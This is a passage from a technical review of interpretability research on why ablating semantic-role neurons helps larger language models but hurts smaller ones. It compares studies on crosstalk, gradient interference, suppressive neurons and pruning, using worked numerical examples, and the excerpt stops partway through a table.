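where η is the learning rate and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two errors. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on A also helps B. If they point in opposite directions, it makes B worse, and if they are at right angles, it has almost no effect on B.

A frozen model has no gradient interference, but it can still have plenty of crosstalk. Conversely, the gradients from two tasks might conflict at a neuron during training until the neuron serves only one of them, which leaves no crosstalk in that neuron. Deleting a neuron from a finished model can remove crosstalk, but it cannot reverse the effects of past training.

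Griffiths and Musolesi removed the neurons before fine-tuning, so the gain in the largest custom model could involve either problem. The neurons might have caused errors in the fine-tuned model or made fine-tuning less effective. To test for gradient interference, researchers could compare the gradients for Agent questions with those for Theme questions, which dominate the training data, and repeat the comparison without the Agent neurons. If the neurons cause the conflict, removing them should make the gradients oppose each other less.

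### A change of sign without more crosstalk

A neuron in superposition can help with one feature and cause errors on another. Deleting it improves performance only if the errors outweigh the help, so the effect of deletion can change sign even if the crosstalk stays the same.

Suppose a neuron always adds 0.3 to the score of the right answer, but also adds 0.9 to a wrong answer when an unrelated feature is present. The model picks the answer with the higher score. Deleting the neuron changes the outcome on two groups of inputs, which make up shares p and q of the total:

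| Share of inputs | Unrelated feature | Right and wrong scores with the neuron | Scores without it | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Present | 1.3 and 1.4 | 1.0 and 0.5 | Corrects an error |
| q | Absent | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 | Causes an error |

If the neuron makes no difference to the outcome on other inputs, then

Δ accuracy = p − q

Let p be 0.05 in both a small model and a large one. If q is 0.10 in the small model and 0.02 in the large one, deletion lowers the small model's accuracy by 5 points and raises the large model's by 3 points. The crosstalk is the same in both models, so the sign changes only because the large model depends less on the neuron.

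q could fall because the larger model has other ways to find the right answer. This redundancy cannot make Δ positive on its own, but it can do so by exposing crosstalk that was already there. Δ could become positive even if the crosstalk declined. For example, if p fell to 0.04 while q fell to 0.02, Δ would still rise from −5 points to +2.

This account fits the Pythia results well. If deleting the Agent neurons always corrected 1% of answers, and the share it broke fell from 9.3% to 2.5% and then 0.5%, the effects would be −8.3, −1.5 and +0.5 points, as observed. Other values of p and q would fit equally well, because the experiment gives only their difference.

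The custom models' results require a larger p as well as a smaller q. The smallest model got no Agent questions right after removal, by the reconstructed counts, so removal cannot have corrected any answers. The next model got 12 right, so removal corrected at most 12. The largest had a net gain of 15, so removal corrected at least 15. These counts come from single runs, so the gap between 12 and 15 is not reliable. Also, p can rise without stronger crosstalk, because if the rest of the model improves, the same 0.9 of crosstalk can spoil more answers that would otherwise be right.

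Researchers could measure p and q separately simply by counting how many answers a deletion corrects and how many it breaks.

### Evidence for overlap in the Agent study

Griffiths and Musolesi cite three measurements as signs that role information is more distributed or overlapping, but none shows that crosstalk increases with size.

The correlations average 0.24 within roles and 0.10 across roles, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4. If they are roughly normally distributed, a random same-role pair is more correlated than a random different-role pair only about 60% of the time. The selection method probably creates some of the correlation, since neurons with large loadings on the same principal component tend to vary together.

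The positive average for different roles is more interesting because each question asks about only one role. A neuron active on all Agent questions and no others would therefore have a correlation of about −0.15 with a neuron that did the same for Time. An average of +0.10 suggests that the neurons also respond to something in common, such as the length or topic of the sentence. But neurons that vary together do not necessarily cause errors, because crosstalk requires later layers to respond to one feature as if it were another. The correlations are also little evidence about the effect of size, because Griffiths and Musolesi fit a trend with depth, in which neurons for the same role stand out more clearly from the others in later layers.

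The second measurement is the share of variation in the final layer that the first two principal components explain. This share falls as models get larger, which Griffiths and Musolesi take as a sign that larger models have more distributed representations. But the larger models also have more neurons in that layer, and two components out of thousands will usually explain less than two out of hundreds. The table compares the results with an even spread, in which every component explains the same amount.

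| Custom model | MLP neurons in the layer | Explained by two components | With an even spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 512 | 19.2% | 0.39% | 49 |
| 3.2M | 1,024 | 14.8% | 0.20% | 76 |
| 18.9M | 2,048 | 10.1% | 0.10% | 103 |
| 56.7M | 3,072 | 7.3% | 0.07% | 112 |

The two components explain more of the variance in the larger models, relative to an even spread. This ratio isn't a good measure of concentration either, but it shows that the falling percentages could come from the number of neurons alone. PCA also counts all variation between examples, most of which may have nothing to do with semantic roles.

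The third measurement is the count of attention layers and MLP blocks that matter for Agents, which also covers GPT-2.

| Model | Components needed for 80% of the effect on Agent F1 | Total components | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom 0.4M | 2.3 | 4 | 58% |
| Custom 3.2M | 4.7 | 8 | 58% |
| Custom 18.9M | 6.3 | 12 | 53% |
| Custom 56.7M | 7.3 | 16 | 46% |
| GPT-2 124M | 11.3 | 24 | 47% |
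| GPT-2 355M | 21.3 | 48 | 44% |

Griffiths and Musolesi describe this as a move from concentrated to distributed organisation, although the important components make up a slightly smaller share of the total in the larger models.

Even this small fall in the share may be partly an artefact of counting whole components. If four components mattered equally, three would account for only 75% of the effect, so all four would be needed to reach 80%. With 48 equal components, 39 would be enough, or 81% of them. The measure therefore tends to give higher shares in models with few components.

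It also does not predict what happens when the Agent neurons are removed. The largest custom model and the smaller GPT-2 have almost the same share (46% and 47%), but removing Agent neurons raises performance in the custom model and lowers it in GPT-2.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Dravid and colleagues provide much better evidence on how neurons change as models get larger. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which behave similarly in separately trained models. They ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart.

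The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons, R, followed a power law in the total number of neurons, N:

R = cNᵅ

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the number of neurons produces 52% more Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons falls by 24%. The pattern did not appear in untrained networks. It also disappeared when Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same text.

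Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, with their output columns aligning with a smaller set of tokens. The other neurons' output columns showed almost no such preference at any model size. Larger models therefore have a growing minority of selective neurons alongside a much larger, less selective majority. Dravid and colleagues found the same split in most of the vision models they tested, although one family, DINOv3, did not follow the power law.

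Dravid and colleagues compared a Rosetta neuron in Pythia 6.9B with a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer. The Rosetta neuron's strongest responses were to JavaScript, and the other neuron also seemed to respond to JavaScript. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. The Rosetta neuron achieved an F1 of 0.98. The other scored 0.09, slightly above the 0.06 from random selection, because it also responded to other web code. A neuron can therefore seem much more specialised than it is when only its strongest responses are examined.

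### A model of limited capacity

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues treat clean representation as a limited resource. A network has N neurons but more than N features, ranked by importance, and the importance of the feature with rank r is

wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, measured at the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The score is the variance that the feature contributes to that neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature contributes three times as much variance as all other sources together.

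Cleaner features are more useful, but with diminishing returns, and the total amount of isolation is proportional to the number of neurons. The network therefore solves

maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. At the best solution, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, so wᵣ ÷ (1 + sᵣ) is the same for all of them. This gives

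sᵣ = (r₀ ÷ r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

The cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to produce a Rosetta neuron. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

With β = 2, quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles the cutoff. If it starts at 100, the isolation scores change as follows.

| Rank of feature | Isolation before | Isolation after |
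|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

Extra neurons make the clean features cleaner and bring some new ones above the cutoff. A long tail of less important features remains mixed together, and it grows with the network, but no individual feature becomes less isolated. If a model represents Agents as a single feature whose rank stays the same, the theory predicts less crosstalk for Agents in larger models, or at worst no change.

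The theory assumes that networks allocate capacity optimally, an assumption that Dravid and colleagues do not derive from how training works. Their simulations reproduced the power law, but the researchers had built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons. The simulations therefore confirm that the matching method would detect such a pattern, but do not show that optimal allocation produces it in real networks. The researchers also did not measure the effects of deleting Rosetta neurons, so they do not show that models depend on these neurons more than on others.

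### Competition between common and rare tasks

Gradient interference seems to decline with size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied why larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss. They began with a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks through a shared layer of N neurons. Each task k has a frequency πₖ and needs several features, and λₖⱼ is the contribution of its feature j. The utility of a feature is

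uₖⱼ = πₖλₖⱼ

The best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and a second makes up the other 15%, and each has three features, contributing 1, 0.25 and 0.11. Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task, and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare one. A network with two neurons uses both for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A third neuron goes to the rare task's main feature.

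A network must also remember what it learned from a rare task until the next example arrives. In the simplest case Huang and colleagues consider, a single neuron learns two unrelated tasks. After an update on the rare task, each step on the common task shrinks the neuron's alignment with the rare task by a factor of about 1 − 2η. With η = 0.01, only 13% of the alignment remains after 100 such steps, so the network keeps relearning the rare task and forgetting it.

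Width helps because a wider network can finish learning the common tasks. Let δ be the part of the common tasks' signal that the network has not yet captured. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient from those tasks, G, satisfies

|G| ≤ 2√(λ₁δ)

where λ₁ is the strength of the strongest common feature. If δ falls by a factor of 100, this upper limit falls by a factor of ten. Common tasks then barely change the weights, and the network can gradually build up what it learns from rare ones.

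Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added an artificial task in which each of 100 random tokens had a hidden value from 0 to 99. The model saw two tokens and had to predict whether the first had the lower value. Examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the task at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. Spacing the examples further apart made learning worse even when the total number of examples was the same, which supports the idea that forgetting is part of the problem.

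They compared gradients directly in only three of the models, using the first-layer neurons most involved in the task. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would improve performance on the task. It averaged 0.10 (standard deviation 0.09) in the model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero (standard deviation 0.02) in the model with 1 billion.

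Updates in similar directions should help the task, so a positive average similarity does not mean that ordinary text was undoing it. The variation in similarity from batch to batch is better evidence of interference in the smaller model. Similarity varied less in the larger model, partly because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. The 1-billion-parameter model's residual stream is about 11 times as wide, which would reduce random similarities by a factor of about 3.3, while the standard deviation fell by a factor of 4.5. The result still holds if width explains part of the drop, because more room for separate directions is one way that size could reduce interference.

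These findings make gradient interference an unlikely explanation for the Agent reversal. The theory predicts that rare features in small networks will be affected most, but Griffiths and Musolesi report interference from a frequent role in their larger models. Time questions are less than half as frequent as Agent questions in their data, yet the Time neurons remained useful at every size.

### Ways to reconcile the findings

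The Agent neurons might belong to the less selective majority. This majority becomes a larger share of a model's neurons as the model grows, so a search for Agent neurons may find more of these less selective ones. PCA makes this more likely because it favours neurons whose activations vary a lot, whether or not they respond to only one thing. The JavaScript example shows that a neuron can look specialised and still respond to many other things.

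However, Griffiths and Musolesi chose the Time neurons in the same way, and those became more important in the larger GPT-2, so the explanation would have to apply to Agents but not to Time.

Researchers could check this easily, because Dravid and colleagues have already matched neurons in four of the five GPT-2 and Pythia models that Griffiths and Musolesi used. They would only need to identify which Agent neurons are also Rosetta neurons, then remove those and the remaining Agent neurons separately. If mixed neurons explain the fading effect, removing the Rosetta neurons should still make the larger models perform worse, while removing the others should have little effect or improve performance.

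Another possibility is that the findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Dravid and colleagues measure how cleanly neurons respond, Huang and colleagues measure how training updates interact, and Griffiths and Musolesi measure the balance between the correct and incorrect answers that a neuron causes. The example with p and q shows that this balance can become positive even as crosstalk declines. This explanation seems the most plausible for the fading in GPT-2 and Pythia, since it requires only a growing number of other ways to find the Agent. It is less convincing for the largest custom model, where removal must have corrected at least 15 answers.

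That model may also be outside the range of the other findings. It has 24,576 MLP neurons, fewer than the smallest language models that Dravid and colleagues studied. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, within the range of the OLMo models, but those models were trained on up to 2,000 times as much text. With so little training text for its size, the custom model may have used some of its neurons to memorise particular articles. If Agent neurons also helped to memorise articles, they could produce errors on new sentences.

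Training the same architecture on much more text, with everything else unchanged, would test this. If removing the Agent neurons then brought no gain, the original gain would be due to the shortage of data and not the size of the model.

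## Suppressive neurons and miscoordination

Deleting a neuron might improve performance for reasons other than crosstalk. A component can be harmful, meaning the model does better without it. It can be suppressive, lowering the score of an answer that the rest of the model supports, which may hurt on one test and help on another. Or it can be miscoordinated, meaning it is useful by itself but lowers performance when another component is also active. Griffiths and Musolesi use "miscoordinated" and "interfering" almost interchangeably, although the two claims need different evidence.

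### Telling harm from miscoordination

Suppose removing component A raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8. The table shows three ways A could combine with another component, B, to produce this result.

| | Both active | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is harmful | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and B are both harmful | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
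| A and B are miscoordinated | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

If only A is harmful, it makes the model 0.2 worse whether or not B is active, so the interaction is zero. Removing B alone would show that B is useful. But if removing either one alone helps, the two components could be harmful or miscoordinated, and we can tell which only by removing them together. Removing both gives the best performance if they are harmful and the worst if they are miscoordinated, because in that case the model needs one of them.

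Redundancy also gives a negative interaction, since the model still performs well after losing either component but not after losing both. But redundant components do no harm together, whereas a miscoordinated pair does worse than either component alone.

Two components can be miscoordinated without working against each other. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit of the right answer but, through crosstalk, also add 3.5 to the logit of a wrong answer that starts much lower.

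| Active components | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | −2 | Wrong answer 1 |
| A only | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Right answer |
| B only | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Right answer |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 5 | Wrong answer 2 |

Either component alone is enough for the right answer to beat the first wrong answer, but with both, the other wrong answer scores highest. Their contributions to each logit add up, so the interaction is zero when measured in logits. Measured in right answers on this one question, it is −2. An experiment should therefore report the interaction in both logits and right answers.

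### Suppressors that improve a model

The best-known suppressor is an attention head in the smallest GPT-2. As Ahmad and colleagues recount, McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that this head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting. The behaviour is called copy suppression because it counteracts other heads that copy a word from earlier in the text. In the "Mary and John" task, the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and this head lowers the logit of "Mary". Deleting it makes the model favour the right answer more strongly.

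That doesn't make the head harmful, because a model can also be too confident. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time, but would give its favoured answer a probability of 0.9. A suppressor lowers this to 0.7. The table shows the loss, which is −ln of the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

| | With the suppressor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the favoured answer is right | 0.36 | 0.11 |
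| Loss when the favoured answer is wrong | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Average loss | 0.61 | 0.76 |

On average the suppressor improves the model. But a test that used only questions the model gets right would make the suppressor look harmful, because removing it would lower the loss from 0.36 to 0.11. Accuracy would not change, since the model picks the same answers either way.

Restraining confidence therefore cannot explain the gain in Griffiths and Musolesi's largest custom model, which went from 10 right answers to 25. A suppressor could explain that gain only if it had pushed right answers below wrong ones.

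A suppressor could also work by suppressing a particular rival to the favoured answer. Oskin looked for components like this and found none. For each model, he collected a hundred pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead the model to different confident predictions because of earlier text. The prediction for each passage is a rival answer in the other.

A token lost because the components promoting the winner fired more strongly, by a median of three to five logits. The losing token kept 58% to 73% of the support it had in the passage where it won, and its net support stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs. These results count against circuits for "not this token", which should suppress the losing token specifically. Removing eight of the winner's promoters changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs. Removing eight of the components that suppressed the loser made it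 win in only 8% to 26%, and Oskin found that the same removal would have helped any other token as much.

These results don't conflict with copy suppression, which acts on the token currently ranked highest. But they suggest that if the Agent neurons caused some of the model's errors, they more likely did so by promoting wrong answers than by specifically suppressing the right one.

### Opposition that varies with the signal

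Suppression can also depend on what the rest of the model is doing. The most detailed evidence comes from Ahmad and colleagues, whose work on self-repair varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They tested four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. The models had to answer "True" or "False". In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer.

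They then set the core to a chosen dose, λ:

a(λ) = m − (λ ÷ 2) × D

Here m is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and D is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 gives it the same activation on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it its activation on the other statement.

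Any ablation corresponds to some dose. If an ablation sets the neuron to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ D

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3 and D is −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 3 ÷ (−4) = −1.5. Zero ablation would therefore give the model stronger evidence of falsehood than the false statement does, rather than just removing the evidence that the statement is true.

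Mean ablation gives an average dose of about zero when the reference data are balanced, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from zero. If a neuron barely distinguishes the two statements, D is small and the dose is large. The largest dose in this study was 5.1. In the "Mary and John" task, mean-ablating one name mover gave doses outside −1 to 1 for 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for another name mover.

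At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the opposite statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. A negative contribution means that the preference rose, so the component had been opposing the verdict. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

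E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is the component's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope, γ, measures how the component responds to the core. As the core's signal gets stronger, a component with a positive slope (a relay) supports the right verdict more, while one with a negative slope (a counterweight) supports it less or opposes it more.

For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted line on true statements is E = −0.33 − 0.73λ.

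| State of the core | Dose | Contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −1.06 |
| No information | 0 | −0.33 |
| Reversed | −1 | +0.40 |

This neuron opposes whichever verdict the core strongly favours. In the intact model, it opposes the right verdict by about one logit. In the reversed model, the core favours the wrong verdict, so the same opposition helps the right one, as in Ahmad and colleagues' account of self-repair. Researchers who compared only these two models might mistake the neuron for a backup that starts to help once the core fails.

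Of the 81 components tested, 68 followed the pattern, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. That ratio depends on how Ahmad and colleagues picked the components, which all promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. In the "Mary and John" circuit of the smallest GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the core could affect also fitted the pattern. All seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

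The straight line is a good approximation, but it is not exact. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a component's range, and the predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve fitted to the same three doses had less than a sixth of the squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off. The 68 components qualified by having a reliable slope, which shows that they respond to the core but not that the response is exactly straight.

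The model's weights partly predict how strongly a component responds. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later component reads. Closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it can't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as well with the component's contribution in the intact model as with the slope.

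The evidence comes from one True/False task and one small circuit. The researchers kept only pairs of statements that the model judged correctly, which may make counterweights look worse than they are. A component that opposes whatever the core favours will always oppose the truth in such a test, but it would help on statements where the core is wrong.

This work suggests how the Agent effect could change sign even if the Agent neurons stay the same. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.3 on its own and has a slope of −0.5. If the other evidence about the Agent is weak, with a dose of 0.2, the neuron contributes +0.2. If it is at full strength, with a dose of 1, the neuron contributes −0.2. Larger models probably get stronger evidence about Agents from other components, so the same kind of neuron could help a small model but reduce support for the right answer in a large one.

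However, Ahmad and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes. A counterweight is also unlikely to change many answers, because it lowers the probability of the answer that the core supports but usually leaves that answer ranked first. In the custom models, removal must have changed the top answer on at least 15 questions.

### Good and bad neurons

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that some neurons make a model answer wrongly in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. They studied MLP neurons in LLaMA 2 7B, Baichuan 2 7B and LLaMA 2 13B on four multiple-choice tasks: identifying the type of a named entity, dividing a sentence into phrases, judging the sentiment of a film review and answering a commonsense question.

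For each task, they used five example questions to estimate how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the right option. The method, integrated gradients, increases a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effects. They repeated this with the options in three different orders so that a neuron would not score well just for favouring one letter. They labelled the 100 neurons with the highest totals "good" and the 100 with the lowest "bad". In LLaMA 2 7B, 100 neurons are about 0.03% of the MLP neurons.

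Li and colleagues then set the bad neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 other questions, again in three orders. They report relative changes in accuracy, which the table below converts to accuracy in percent.

| Task | LLaMA 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity type | 60 → 66 | 70 → 83 | 74 → 76 |
| Phrases | No gain | 53 → 61 | 44 → 46 |
| Sentiment | 56 → 70 | 54 → 71 | 57 → 58 |
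| Commonsense | 56 → 61 | 67 → 74 | 66 → 71 |

Removing the bad neurons helped in 11 of 12 cases, while removing random neurons had little effect. Doubling the bad neurons' activations lowered accuracy by an average of 45% of its original value in LLaMA 2 7B, 29% in Baichuan 2 7B and 26% in LLaMA 2 13B. This is a good argument against disruption as the explanation, because if removal had helped only by disturbing the models, doubling the activations would not be expected to have the opposite effect. The models also had no further training after the removal, so the neurons seem to have been pushing the finished models towards wrong answers.

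Silencing the bad neurons helped LLaMA 2 7B more than LLaMA 2 13B on entity types and sentiment, and helped the two about equally on commonsense questions. Only the larger model gained on phrases. Li and colleagues suggest that opposition between neurons grows more intense in larger models, but these results don't support that.

They also conclude that good and bad neurons work through "coordinated interaction", because changing some of each improved performance more than changing only one group. In LLaMA 2 7B, the average relative gain in accuracy was 14.3% from doubling good neurons, 10.8% from silencing bad ones and 16.7% from doing both. But the comparison favours the combination, because they tried mixtures from all good to all bad, in steps of 10%, and reported the best, which could hardly do worse than either group alone. The result is also not evidence of an interaction, because it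 would be unsurprising even if every neuron had its own separate effect, since the strongest 50 of each group should do more than the strongest 100 of one.

Li and colleagues chose neurons because they lowered the probability of the right answer, whereas Griffiths and Musolesi chose neurons because they responded to semantic roles, without considering whether they helped or hurt. An improvement after removal was therefore the expected result for Li and colleagues. Their harmful neurons show that a gain is possible, but not that neurons selective for a task tend to be bad for it.

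### Removing the neurons behind confident answers

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, improved performance by removing neurons that *support* the model's answer. They also used integrated gradients, but measured each neuron's effect on the highest logit, whether or not the answer it represented was right. They reasoned that the neurons contributing most might include some that implement shortcuts, habits that worked on the training data but fail on the task at hand.

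They used ten examples from each benchmark to rank the neurons. They then tried removing the top 5% to 40% of neurons in one layer at a time and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the examples. They ran the resulting model on the test questions without retraining it.

Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 10.3 points on every benchmark in all four models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Five repetitions with different examples gave an average of 82.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.65 points.

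The selection procedure could easily have overfitted, because ten examples allow only 11 possible accuracies and there were over 200 combinations of layer and percentage. But the gains carried over to separate test questions. On a sentiment benchmark, removing neurons from layer 10 of LLaMA 2 7B reduced the error rate from 20% to zero on the examples and from 11.1% to 6.5% on the test set.

The random control is less convincing. Removing random neurons left Llama 3.1's accuracy unchanged at 63.54% on about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Removing a large random set would probably have changed the score at least slightly. The paper doesn't give the size of the random sets, so they may have been much smaller than the targeted ones.

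It's also unclear whether the neurons were shortcuts. If a model answers "yes" too often on BoolQ, pruning could raise its score by making that answer less frequent, without improving its comprehension of the passages. Counting how often each answer appears before and after pruning would test this.

A neuron can strongly support a model's answers and still lower its accuracy. This might explain the Agent result if the Agent neurons promote the first plausible doer in a sentence, even when the question is about someone else.

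### Whether gains carry over to other tasks

If a neuron is harmful in general, removing it should also help on tasks other than the one used to find it. Ali and colleagues chose the layer and neurons separately for each benchmark, and never tested a model pruned for one benchmark on another. Their results therefore show that pruning can adapt a model to a task, but not that the pruned model generalises better.

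Li and colleagues tested other tasks, with mixed results. Some neurons appeared in the good or bad sets of several tasks. In LLaMA 2 7B, doubling the shared good neurons and silencing the shared bad ones raised average accuracy by 11.2% of its original value. The shared bad neurons may be harmful across tasks. But all four tasks used the same format, with options A to D, so the neurons could instead affect how the model handles that format.

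When Li and colleagues left out the shared neurons, improving one task could damage another.

| Task they tried to improve | Change in sentiment accuracy | Change in commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +10.7% | −11.8% |
| Commonsense | −18.3% | +10.7% |

These are relative changes. Each combines doubling up to several hundred good neurons with silencing several hundred bad ones, so the table doesn't show how much of the damage came from the silencing. Still, it shows that neurons that look bad on one test could be useful on another.

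*Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) multiplies the activations of GPT-2 neurons that are more active on a task than on neutral text. Multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this one-sided conflict to the order of the layers, since a change in layer 8 affects every later layer, while the arithmetic in layer 8 is already finished by layer 21.

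The order of the layers can only be part of the explanation. The result of the arithmetic still has to pass through layer 21 to reach the output, so a change there could alter the answer. Another possibility is that arithmetic had almost no room to get worse. The model assigned correct arithmetic answers probabilities of only 0.003 to 0.026, so a drop of 8 points was impossible.

The finding is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Akhtar and colleagues write that the arithmetic intervention has "almost no effect" on poetry, and they don't define their measure of fluency. Even if the drop is real, removing the arithmetic neurons might not improve poetry, because poetry could depend on their normal activity and still get worse when that activity is 2.5 times as high.

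In the Agent experiment, removing the Agent neurons raised scores on other roles as well as on Agents, so there is no sign of a trade-off within the question-answering task. But the neurons might still help predict ordinary text, which the model originally learned to do. An easy test would be to measure the pre-trained model's loss on new Wikipedia articles with and without them. If removing them raises the loss, they are useful in general and hurt only this task, but if it lowers the loss, they are harmful more broadly.

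### Co-activation and joint removal

Part of Griffiths and Musolesi's evidence for miscoordination is that neurons selective for the same role tend to be active together. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) use similar evidence in *Distributed Specialization*. They looked for neurons that matter for predicting rare tokens in Pythia and GPT-2 models with 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced each neuron in the last MLP block with its average activation and measured the change in loss on rare tokens. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large influence, but no such group stood out on common tokens.

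Liu and colleagues then tested whether these rare-token neurons are coordinated. They applied PCA to the neurons' activations and measured the effective dimension, which is the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variation. For 100 neurons, this would be about 95 if they all varied independently and by similar amounts, and 1 if they always rose and fell together.

| Model | Effective dimension per neuron, rare-token neurons | Random neurons |
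|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The rare-token neurons were more coordinated in this sense in all five models, although most of their variation was still independent. But neurons can be active together without affecting each other's usefulness. Two neurons that always fire together could each add 0.5 to the right answer's logit, for a total of 1. They could also duplicate each other or jointly promote a wrong answer, as in the example with three answers. The effective dimension would be the same in each case.

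Liu and colleagues' measure of influence also does not distinguish neurons that help from neurons that hurt, because it averages the absolute change in loss. A neuron that lowers the loss by 0.1 gets the same score as one that raises it by 0.1, so some of the influential rare-token neurons could be suppressive. Keeping the sign would show how many are, and removing the neurons in pairs or groups would show whether they work together.

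The same is true of Griffiths and Musolesi's study. Its correlations measure co-activation, and its ablations remove the neurons for only one role at a time, without comparing the removal of part of a group with the removal of all of it. Griffiths and Musolesi also don't specify what the Agent neurons are supposed to be miscoordinated with. Their results are compatible with miscoordination, but their experiments don't measure it.

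The Agent and Manner neurons would be a good pair to test by removing both groups together. By the reconstructed counts, the largest custom model answered 27 of 500 questions correctly when intact, 56 without the Agent neurons and 50 without the Manner neurons. If the two groups are separately harmful, the gains of 29 and 23 should add up to give about 79 correct answers when both are removed. If the groups are miscoordinated with each other, removing both should give fewer correct answers than removing either one, perhaps even fewer than the intact model gives.

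A result in between would be harder to interpret because the baseline is doubtful. Suppose that none of these neurons matter and the model normally gets about 53 questions right, but got only 27 in the one intact run. Removing both groups would then also give about 53. The interaction would be 53 + 27 − 56 − 50 = −26 questions, which looks like miscoordination but comes entirely from one bad run. Griffiths and Musolesi would need to repeat the intact run several times before they could learn anything from a joint removal.

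## How removal effects change with model size in other studies

Removing the Agent neurons hurt Griffiths and Musolesi's smaller models and helped their larger ones. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they removed attention heads that help a model pick the right name in sentences like the "Mary and John" example. Their three smaller models did slightly better without the heads, while their three larger models did clearly worse. In other studies, the effects shrank as models grew or hardly changed.

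### Splitting a removal into its parts

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why compressing a language model can do more damage when the model is large. In six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they zeroed the outputs of "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name and raise its logit. Without training the models further, they measured the logit difference m between the right name and the name that the sentence repeats.

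They split the effect of each removal as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H, output harm | How far m falls. It is positive when removal hurts, so H = −Δ |
| D, contribution removed | How much the removed heads were adding directly to m |
| R, suppression released | How much less the copy-suppression heads now take away from m |
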